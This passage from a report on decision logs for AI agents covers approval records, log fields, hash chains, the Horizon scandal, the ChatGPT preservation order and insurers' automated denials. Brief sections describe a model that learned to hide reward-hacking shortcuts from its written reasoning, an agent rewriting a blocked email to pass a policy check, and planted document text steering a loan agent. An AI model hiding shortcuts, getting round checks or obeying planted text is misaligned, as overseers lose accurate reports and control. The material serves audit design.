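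The first condition is therefore an independent record that no relevant action can bypass. An auditor should compare this record with the agent's log in both directions. A delivery missing from the agent's log is a gap in the log, and a logged email that never reached the gateway may not have been sent.

The second condition is that the approval must cover the exact action and be recorded by a system outside the agent's control. The same proof applies if the agent's software keeps the record, because the log could show an approval both in a version of March where Alvarez approved an email and in one where nobody did. The approval must cover the exact action because a general permission to send email would have covered emails to the press as well as to the lawyer.

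Kasselman (2026) takes the same view in *AI-Auth*, a draft technical standard whose co-authors include engineers at Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. Under the draft, a confirmation inside the agent's own interface is not an authorization by itself, and developers must tie it to a grant from the authorization server. The server could ask the user through a separate channel, such as a phone notification. The draft was adopted in September 2026 by a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

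Another draft on the IETF's website describes a signed permit that records the exact request someone authorised, and a second record of the request the agent actually sent. An auditor could then detect whether the recipient changed between approval and sending. Neither draft creates a legal duty.

The third condition is a check for completeness, separate from the integrity check. Signatures and hash chains can expose changes to the entries an auditor receives, but they remain valid if an email was never logged, as in state E. *Agentic process evidence* acknowledges the same limit in its own signed records. A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the contents have not changed since signing, but the contents may still be false or incomplete.

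Zhao's three conditions are necessary for a reliable verdict but do not guarantee one. The proofs depend on the gateway and the authorization server keeping accurate records that the agent's team cannot alter. In the example, the firm's IT department runs the gateway and another team at the firm exports the grant log. This separation is a good safeguard against a faulty agent or a careless developer, but a weak one against managers who want to hide an email, because all three logs belong to the same firm. An outsider would at least need to hold regular fingerprints of the logs, and Zhao lists the lack of these as a gap.

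Some actions also have no natural gateway. For example, an agent that edits files on the computer where it runs may leave no trace outside that computer. Zhao has not tested the method. A proper test would involve planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reached the right verdict.

### The fields and the reason for each

Current guidance doesn't contain a complete list of fields. Kasselman's draft has the most specific one, with seven minimum items:

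- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision on whether to allow it
- the time and a linking identifier
- any risk assessment that affected the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

Zhao points out that the list omits the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. An entry reading "send email, allowed" could meet this minimum and still be useless for testing P-7. The security organisation OWASP does ask developers to log arguments. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, published draft documentation templates for datasets and models. The drafts leave whole systems to future work, so they have no set place for an approval step.

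Nian, Yuan and colleagues prove in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. In one of their examples, a log records that an agent queried a database but not the query or the result. In another, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied or bypassed the check. The log should therefore also record blocked attempts and retries.

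Some of the best evidence comes from *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), which describes agents that the team deployed to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that the agents' tool calls were logged, but that nobody could trace the logs to the cases they belonged to. It also found that the agents were consulting an outdated policy, which had led them to demand extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The team had missed both problems when it tested the system against attacks. This is the team's account of its own work, but people rarely invent failures of this kind.

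*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes between replaying a decision and judging it. Suppose a fraud detection system gives a payment a risk score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for human review, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator who has the model and the input can reproduce the score. To judge whether the payment should have gone through, the investigator also needs to know why the threshold was 0.75 for payments of that type.

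The table combines these sources. Its last column matters as much as the second, because a field that only the agent fills in is weak evidence.

| Field | Reason to record it | Best writer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Shows what the user asked and what the agent read, including any instructions that an attacker hid in a document | The software that runs the agent |
| Model and tool versions | Lets an investigator rerun the same system. The model that answered may not be the one that the firm requested. | The supplier of each |
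| Policy version | Shows which rule applied, and exposes an outdated one | The system that stores the firm's policies |
| Action and its arguments | "Send email" means little without the recipient and the attachment. | The agent and, separately, the gateway |
| Result | Distinguishes a delivered email from a blocked, failed or repeated one | The gateway |
| Approver | Identifies the account that authorised the action | The authorization server |
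| Time of approval | An approval given after the email went out does not satisfy P-7. | The authorization server |
| Overrides | Shows what the system proposed, what a person changed and the reason given | The program in which the person made the change |
| Linking identifier | Lets an auditor join records that different systems wrote | The system that starts the task, with every other system copying it |

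The last field is easy to overlook. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often capture isolated events. An auditor has to connect what the user wanted, which agents passed the task on, what the firm authorised and what happened. If one agent hands a task to a second, and only the second agent's actions carry an identifier, the auditor can't trace the task back through the first agent to the user.

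An entry for the compliant email might look like this. It extends Zhao's record for tx-19 with invented values for the missing fields.

```
Linking identifier:  tx-19
Sent:                2026-03-04 10:02:14 UTC
Acting for:          user alvarez
Agent:               doc-agent 2.4.1
Model requested:     model-m
Model used:          model-m, release 2026-02-10
Tool:                send_email 3.2
Policy:              P-7, version 3
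Input:               request 88, folder 14 (stored separately)
Recipient:           counsel@example.org
Attachment hash:     9f2c...e1
Approved by:         user alvarez, grant g-5531
Approved at:         10:02:11
Override:            none
Result:              delivered 10:02:15
```

The approval and delivery lines here are only copies. An auditor would need to use the linking identifier to find the original entries in the server's and the gateway's own logs, then compare them with the copies.

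The entry contains a hash of the attachment instead of the attachment itself, which keeps a confidential document out of a log that many people may read. A reader can use the hash to check that a file is the right one but not to recover its contents, so the hash loses most of its value if the firm deletes the original. Kasselman's draft takes a similar approach to access credentials, citing advice to log an identifier or a hash and never the full credential. According to VDE's summary of the draft international standard on AI logging, outside readers would need permission and would have to guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion.

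Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a delay nobody would notice in an email. Storage and privacy are more serious constraints than speed. Solozobov suggests three levels of detail, from a few required fields to a complete record, so a firm could keep full entries for external emails and brief ones for internal summaries.

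### The reasons for a refused loan

American lenders that refuse an application must be able to give the main reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Telling an applicant only that her score was too low is not enough.

Suppose the woman the bank refused because of another person's debt scored 612, and the cut-off was 620. The log correctly records every input, the score, the cut-off and the model version. It still doesn't show why she scored 612, because the model combined dozens of facts and the log doesn't record how much each one mattered.

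If the bank still has the same version of the model, it can find out by experiment why the applicant was refused. It removes the debt, reruns the application and gets 655. It then restores the debt, adds two years to her time in her current job, and gets 626. Either change would have got her the loan, but the debt lowered her score by 43 points and the short employment by only 14, so the debt looks like the main reason. The log made this experiment possible but did not contain either figure.

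The result depends partly on which changes the bank compares. Neither the law nor the model makes two years the right amount to add, and adding five might have raised her score as much as removing the debt did. Factors can also interact, so that a debt matters more for someone with a short work history. A traditional scorecard mostly avoids these problems because it awards a fixed number of points for each fact. With a more complex model, the bank has to choose a method for ranking reasons, and it should also record that choice.

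If the bank tells her that the main reason was an unpaid debt, that explanation is probably an accurate account of what it considered, even though the debt was not hers. The explanation is also the most useful thing the bank could tell her, because she will recognise the mistake at once.

Agents make the reasons for a decision harder to trace. In the system Guda and colleagues describe, one agent fetched documents, another drew conclusions from them, and a third combined the results. Logging each model call did not show which document had contributed what, so the team also had to record the messages between agents. All the agent frameworks in the deployment needed extra software to produce a record of each decision that would support a refusal notice. Guda and colleagues also warn that text planted in an applicant's documents could change the outcome. The lender would then unknowingly send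 out wrong reasons, which would still break the rule.

Regulators have become less explicit about this duty. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer finance regulator, told lenders that used AI not to pick reasons from its sample form unless they were the real ones. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the requirement is in Regulation B, and amendments in 2026 left it unchanged. American lenders therefore have a clear duty to give accurate reasons, and need good records to meet it, but they have to work out for themselves what a log of an agent's decision should contain.

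### Should the log include the model's written reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text looks like the missing explanation. If the agent wrote "the unpaid debt is decisive", it seems the bank could copy that into its letter. *Agentic process evidence* lists such reasoning among the events a session log can contain.

An accident at Google shows the risk of relying on a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though the fall in mentions was not evidence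 that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can help an auditor decide what to check. Suppose the agent had written, before sending tx-23, that the authorization server was not responding and that the agent would accept a confirmation in the chat window instead. The auditor would then know to check for an outage. Such an admission is useful evidence, though the auditor would need to confirm it and could infer very little if it were missing.

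A mandate could also spoil this evidence. If regulators fined companies for what appears in a model's reasoning, companies would have a motive to train their models to write more innocent-looking reasoning. Google did this by accident, and cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write there. A sensible rule would probably require companies to keep the reasoning unedited for a limited time, separate from the main entry and open to few readers, since it may contain personal data. Penalties should depend on what the system did. A lender that quotes the model to justify its stated reasons should also have to test whether those reasons affected the decision.

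### What an approver understood

Even in state B, where all three records agree, the auditor knows only that someone using Alvarez's account approved a named file for a named recipient. Alvarez may have read the document carefully, glanced at its title or misunderstood what it was. Solozobov finds the same limit with overrides, because the data don't show whether a reviewer reconsidered the decision or treated the review as a formality.

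The sample entry shows when Alvarez approved the grant but not when the request appeared on the screen. Recording both times, and a copy of what the screen displayed, would help a little. An auditor could then spot approvals too quick for anyone to have read the document, a pattern that matters in the review of health insurance claims. A long gap is weaker evidence that Alvarez read the document, since Alvarez may have been doing something else.

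Zhao argues that asking people to approve every email separately may encourage them to agree automatically, and that an auditor can check a batch approval equally well if it names the documents and the recipient. This seems right for a folder of similar documents going to one lawyer, but approving a batch would be riskier if it mixed routine papers with one sensitive file.

No field in the log can establish whether an attachment disclosed someone's identity, so a person or another AI system has to read the attachment. The records also cannot show whether any email bypassed all of them, whether P-7 was a sensible policy, or who is legally responsible for the message to the press.

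The firm could test whether its staff check emails before approving them. It could occasionally slip a request with the wrong recipient in among the real ones, block that email from being sent even if someone approved it, and count how many people noticed the mistake. This would show an auditor how often employees catch such mistakes, but not what Alvarez was thinking on 4 March.

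## Missing, altered and withheld records: a database test and the Post Office Horizon cases

An auditor can compare an agent's log with a mail gateway's log only if both logs are intact and their holders hand them over. Software can reveal most changes to a log and, with some outside help, missing entries. It cannot make the holder read the log or show it to anyone, and failures to do so were a large part of what went wrong in the British Post Office's Horizon cases.

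### How a hash chain works

A hash function produces the kind of short code that identified the attachment in the agent's email log, and it can also link the entries of a log together. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

```
h_i = SHA-256( h_(i-1) || e_i )
```

`e_i` is entry number i and `h_i` is its code. The symbol `||` joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used public hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, `h_0`.

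Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a shop, and its log has three entries. The table uses invented four-character codes, but real codes usually have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, refund of £450, allowed | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 10:05, refund of £20, allowed | a41c | 7be9 |
| 3 | 10:09, refund of £900, allowed | 7be9 | d208 |

If an employee later changes the first refund to £45, an auditor who recalculates that entry's code will not get a41c. The employee could replace the code too, but then the second entry's code would not match, and if the employee replaced that one, the third would not match.

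Deleting the third entry triggers no such warning. The other two still match their codes, so the shorter chain passes every check, and the log no longer shows the £900 refund. An employee with full control of the log could also change the first entry and recalculate all three codes, because anyone can run the hash function.

A checkpoint held by another party exposes both tricks. Suppose that every hour the shop sends its outside auditor the number of entries and the latest code, here "3, d208". If the shop later produces a chain with only two entries, or one whose third code isn't d208, the auditor knows the chain isn't the original. The auditor learns nothing about the customers from the code, but can't use it to restore a lost entry either. Entries written since the last checkpoint can still disappear without the auditor noticing, so more frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries at risk.

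### Testing whether a log survives a crash

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system designed never to lose the newest log entries. An agent must ask the system for permission before each action. The system checks the request against the organisation's rules, writes its decision to a hash chain in a database, and answers only after the database has saved the entry to disk. If it cannot save the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision.

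After an error, the "fail-closed" setting stops the agent from acting, while "fail-open" lets it act but requires it to leave a note that nobody checked the action. The product's default is fail-open, so customers who want the stronger protection have to choose fail-closed.

Shaw ran the system 70 times for 75 seconds each, at 30 requests per second. Five runs had no fault, and the others covered 13 kinds of fault, with five runs for each, including a crashed database, a frozen database, a broken network connection and a full disk. Most faults began 20 seconds into the run and ended at 40 seconds. The program that sent the requests kept its own list of the answers it received, and a separate checker compared this list with the chain.

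Of the 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and each decision was in the chain exactly once. Most of the other requests received an error.

A perfect score could also mean that the checker was unable to detect losses. Shaw therefore weakened the system by letting the database confirm an entry before saving it to disk, and crashed it in five more runs. Every run lost at least one decision that the client had already received, for a total of seven. All five chains still passed verification, so an auditor with only the chain would have found nothing wrong.

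The protection slows the system. When 99 percent of answers had to arrive within half a second, one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second over five repetitions, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9. That is ample for refunds but far below the roughly 1,500 trades per second that Knight Capital's faulty router made. Customers have separate chains, so four of them together managed about three times as many decisions as one. A slow connection to the database reduced speed much more. With a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction, the system delivered about one decision per second.

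Failing closed also reduces availability. While the database was down, the system refused nearly everything. A shop can postpone refunds for 20 seconds, but a hospital might reasonably prefer an unrecorded alarm to no alarm, so a law that required every system to fail closed would sometimes do harm.

The chain records decisions, not the actions carried out. In 287 cases it contained a decision that never reached the client, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second timeout in the product's client software. A refund total calculated from the chain might therefore include refunds that never happened. In a separate test of 17,810 calls, Shaw checked what the application did, and no fail-closed action ran without a recorded approval.

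The tests all ran on one laptop with one design, and Shaw built both the system and the checker. Shaw warns against treating the 125,112 decisions as independent trials, because the danger is concentrated in the fraction of a second around each fault, and most faults occurred only five times. The tests did not include a power failure, and Shaw assumed that every action went through the system and that its operator was honest. A dishonest operator could delete the newest entries before a checkpoint covered them, and Shaw's exports sometimes had several hundred entries not yet covered.

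### What the Post Office's records showed

Horizon is accounting software with no AI in it. A company that is now part of Fujitsu built and ran it, and the Post Office introduced it in all its branches in 2000. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to make their cash and stock agree with Horizon's figures every four or five weeks. When money seemed to be missing, the Post Office generally held them responsible.

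The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. In May 2024 Parliament quashed such convictions by statute, an unusual step. The public inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes some people who had to repay small sums and others who went to prison.

A group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office, and the High Court ruled on the software in December 2019. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and its successor did not deserve the confidence that the Post Office placed in it before 2017. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 faults that had caused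 lasting errors in branch accounts.

One of the faults resembles the problem of the missing third refund. When an engineer replaced a branch's counter computer, the new machine was supposed to copy all earlier entries from a neighbouring machine or a backup disk before writing its own. Sometimes it started writing too early. In one case it had copied entries up to number 660 and then wrote a new number 661, although the backup disk already held further entries. A hash chain on the new machine would have verified, because the new entry followed correctly from number 660. Fujitsu's staff could recover overwritten entries from the backup, but only if they knew something was missing. Their file on this fault, opened in 2000 and last updated in 2007, refers to 88 incident reports.

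Slow investigation could also make evidence unavailable. One subpostmaster reported a problem on 29 June, but the system had archived the branch's data by the time the report reached Fujitsu's specialists. The specialists asked the subpostmaster for more information, and the matter apparently went no further. The largest discrepancy at that branch was £323.32.

### Who controlled the Horizon evidence

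Horizon had something close to a good decision log. Fujitsu held a secure audit store containing a full record of what happened in each branch, including keystrokes, that nobody was supposed to rewrite. The experts for both sides agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. It relied instead on management reports, including some from the Credence system. Subpostmasters could not search the audit store themselves.

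The Post Office's lawyers argued that it was unrealistic to "crack open" a sealed store hundreds of times a day. Fraser answered that reading a record does not unseal it. He accepted that routine corrections did not require the audit data, but saw no sensible reason to do without it in a serious dispute, least of all in a prosecution. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the price discouraged requests. This was a trivial sum compared with the prison sentence a defendant risked, but the Post Office would have paid it and did not face that risk itself.

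A dispute in Lepton in October 2012 shows how much the choice of record mattered. The Post Office charged a subpostmaster for a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment that had been reversed in the accounts. He paid but denied making the reversal, and he hired a forensic accountant to protect his reputation, which most people would presumably not have done over such a small sum. Credence showed that he had reversed the payment, but a Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the audit data and found that he had not.

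The Post Office's auditor, Ernst & Young (now EY), had warned it about Credence the year before, in March 2011. The auditor reported that an outside supplier's developers could put uncontrolled changes into the live system, including changes to data that the Post Office used as "audit evidence". Several accounts, some of them not tied to a named person, could be used to alter reports without a documented request, test or approval. The auditor warned that someone might manipulate the reports, deliberately or by accident, but the Post Office continued to rely on Credence.

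The audit store had its own weakness in remote access. Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert or change branch transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A write-once archive preserves inserted transactions as faithfully as real ones, so an investigator needs a separate record of who used the access and when. Fraser found that Fujitsu had lacked proper logs of its staff's most powerful access rights. Fujitsu seems to have corrected this only in about 2017. It had also tried to keep these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and may not have fully disclosed them to the Post Office, which had made misleading public statements as a result. The full facts emerged mainly through the evidence of Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee.

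Fujitsu was more candid in its incident reports than in its public statements. In February 2006 one employee wrote that "this bug has been around for years". In other reports, staff blamed the user even though an engineer or one of the Post Office's auditors had watched the fault happen. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 further records of known errors only in September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

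Senior managers had opportunities to look into the problem. On 1 July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's account of a Horizon error. A colleague ordered an urgent review and, later the same day, told the staff to stand down. The Post Office blacked out most of the emails before giving them to the court, and none of its witnesses explained the change of mind.

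The inquiry concluded in its first volume, published in July 2025, that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). That volume focuses on the harm to the victims and on their compensation. The inquiry's chairman said on 8 July 2026 that the remaining five volumes were "some months away", partly because he must give the people he criticises a chance to respond (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

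### The presumption that computers are reliable

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. Since then, as Computer Weekly explains, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

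The presumption saves a lot of pointless effort. Without it, a defendant could demand proof that a phone company's computer worked, even with no reason to doubt it. But a subpostmaster who wanted to challenge the presumption needed the lists of known errors, the audit data and the facts about remote access. Fujitsu had all of these, and the Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, had little incentive to ask for them because the presumption helped its case as long as no evidence of faults came out.

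The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the presumption, with replies due by 15 April 2025. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit, and that the Horizon trial judge saw no simple replacement. Academics at the research project Probable Futures wanted any reform to be continuously monitored and adequately funded, since expertise in new technologies and training for judges can be costly.

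Keir Starmer's government, which had asked for these views, left office in 2026. By early December there was no public sign of an official response, and the presumption still applied.

The ministry's proposed boundary could be hard to apply to AI logs. EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, from a professional body for expert witnesses, reports that the ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not data that a device merely records. The reform would clearly cover a fraud score. A log entry stating that an agent sent an email at 10:02 looks like mere recording, but software wrote it and could have written it wrongly. Horizon's list of transactions would raise the same difficulty. A better test might be whether the other side has a specific reason to dispute the record. If so, the party relying on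 the record would have to disclose the underlying log, the known faults and who had access.

### The ChatGPT logs

Subpostmasters suffered because they could not get access to the records. In 2025, ChatGPT users worried instead about records being kept, when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations they had deleted.

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how ChatGPT reproduced their work. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but in May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in the court's later *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

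According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free service, most paid subscriptions and many business customers' use of its models through other software. OpenAI called the demand an overreach. As the defendant, it had an interest in saying so, but the order did affect very many people with no connection to the lawsuit. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

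The order did not cover businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. These agreements protect privacy well, but a bank that ran a loan agent under one would have no evidence of what the agent did unless it kept its own log.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. It still holds data from April to September, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company must also keep preserving the output of certain accounts that the two sides agreed on.

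In November 2025 Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT logs, after removing details that identified the users. A protective order limits what the recipients may do with them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that, in her view, OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk under those conditions. A district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample is a tiny part of the total.

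OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Both judges rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The offer would have exposed far fewer users, but the newspapers would have had to trust their opponent's search. The Post Office's choice of management reports over audit data is a good reason to be wary of this. Removing names is also an imperfect safeguard, because what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and families can still identify them.

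### Protecting the evidence and the people in it

A mandate for decision logs has to avoid both outcomes. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow, in which a third party holds a copy | The operator cannot lose or rewrite the only copy. | Private data sits in one more place, and the holder may have interests of its own, as Fujitsu did. |
| Restricted access | Few people can misuse the log. OpenAI's legal hold worked this way. | The restriction may shut out the person whom the record accuses. |
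| Redaction | Auditors can look for patterns without learning names. | Free text can still identify people, and a disputed case needs the real identity. |
| Time limits | Data that no longer exists cannot leak. | Evidence may disappear before anyone knows that it matters. |

For most logs, an outside party could hold only the checkpoints in escrow. It could take full copies where a lost record could lead to someone losing their liberty or livelihood. The holder should not also run the system. Fujitsu was a separate company from the Post Office, but it was storing evidence about the quality of its own work.

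Redacting or deleting a name in a hash chain entry changes the entry's hash. Engineers can avoid this by keeping personal details in a separate file and putting only the file's hash in the chain. An operator can then delete the file when European data protection law requires it, and the chain will still verify. A short detail such as a name needs a long random value added before hashing, since anyone could otherwise hash a list of likely names and look for a match. The operator deletes the random value along with the file.

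Both sides' experts should have the same access to records, limited to what the dispute requires. Fraser criticised the Post Office's expert for relying on information from a Fujitsu engineer that the subpostmasters' expert did not have, and repeated his earlier guidance that "experts of like discipline should have access to the same material". Under the same rule for AI logs, a rejected applicant's expert could read the full entry for her case, under a duty of confidentiality, whenever the company's expert can. She would need other people's entries only if she claimed that the system treated a whole group unfairly, and a redacted sample might then be enough.

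As with employers' hiring logs, time limits on keeping logs work best with a duty to preserve the relevant entries once a dispute begins. The order against OpenAI covered millions of conversations because nobody could yet tell which ones mattered. A complaint about a £323.32 discrepancy identifies the branch and the approximate date, so the operator could preserve those entries the same day and let the rest expire on schedule. The duty should start when the operator receives the complaint, because a subpostmaster cannot know when the entries will expire.

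## Human reviewers in practice: health insurance denials

The Post Office had full records of disputed transactions but did not consult them before blaming someone. A common safeguard against such mistakes is to have a person approve each automated decision before it takes effect. American health insurers have done this for years because many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Customers are now suing Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, alleging that those reviews were not real.

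### Cigna: 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") lists tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one necessary. If the codes on a claim match the list, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff.

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors were refusing claims in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

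Refusing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes about 100 hours. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken that doctor about ten years of full-time work.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, seven months after he had taken it. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

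The evidence came from monthly scorecards on which Cigna tracked how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled. The scorecards gave only totals, so they can't show whether a doctor stopped to think about a particular claim. A decision log recording when the doctor opened and signed each case would show that. Unlike Knight Capital's unread warning emails, the scorecards did reach people every month, but as a measure of output. The public learned of them only because reporters obtained them.

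Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that PxDx is simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that it automatically pays 94 percent of claims that go through PxDx, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also said that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

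This correction is partly fair. Refusing to pay for a blood test does less harm than refusing to pay for an operation, and matching codes is a sensible way to pay claims quickly. But the 94 percent figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6 percent, and a limit of 50 per batch still lets a doctor clear all 50 in ten seconds.

Cigna also says PxDx involves no AI, and in its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is even an "algorithm". A law that covered only AI might therefore not apply to PxDx, just as it would not have applied to Horizon.

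### What the Cigna judge has decided

Cigna promised in its health plans that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. It argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system and signed the refusals. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He added that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume that the allegations are true, so Drozd has not found that Cigna broke the law.

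Cigna's control of the records helped it in the same ruling. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx refusal, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letters on file. Those three suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to counter the company's, and they lost their claims over PxDx.

Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages to the remaining plaintiffs by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The stipulation proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court in late October to let them represent other customers as a class.

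### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns elderly people recovering in nursing facilities after a hospital stay. They had Medicare Advantage plans, which provide Medicare benefits through private insurers. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, uses a tool called nH Predict to forecast how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care based on these forecasts instead of doctors' judgement.

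*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among refusals that weren't appealed could be much lower. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of those refusals.

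An internal target seems to be better evidence. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, cites naviHealth documents that set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the forecast number of days. Staff who missed the goal risked discipline.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a tool that helps patients and staff plan future care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at the company. The medical director reviews each patient's clinical information individually.

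Both accounts could be partly true. A physician might conscientiously review every refusal, but if the forecast and the target determine which patients the coordinators refer, and when, the machine would still have a large influence on who loses their care. An auditor would want to know whether the physician saw the forecast, and how often physicians disagreed with it.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed much of the case. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025) lists four dismissed counts, including negligence and insurance bad faith. Federal Medicare law displaced several state-law claims. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

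In March 2026 a magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ruled on what UnitedHealth must disclose. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers:

- policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth began using the tool
- documents on the tool's goals, including whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
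- projected savings on this type of care
- performance, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about it
- the names of staff involved in deciding to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class
- the records and membership of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, as far as they concern nH Predict

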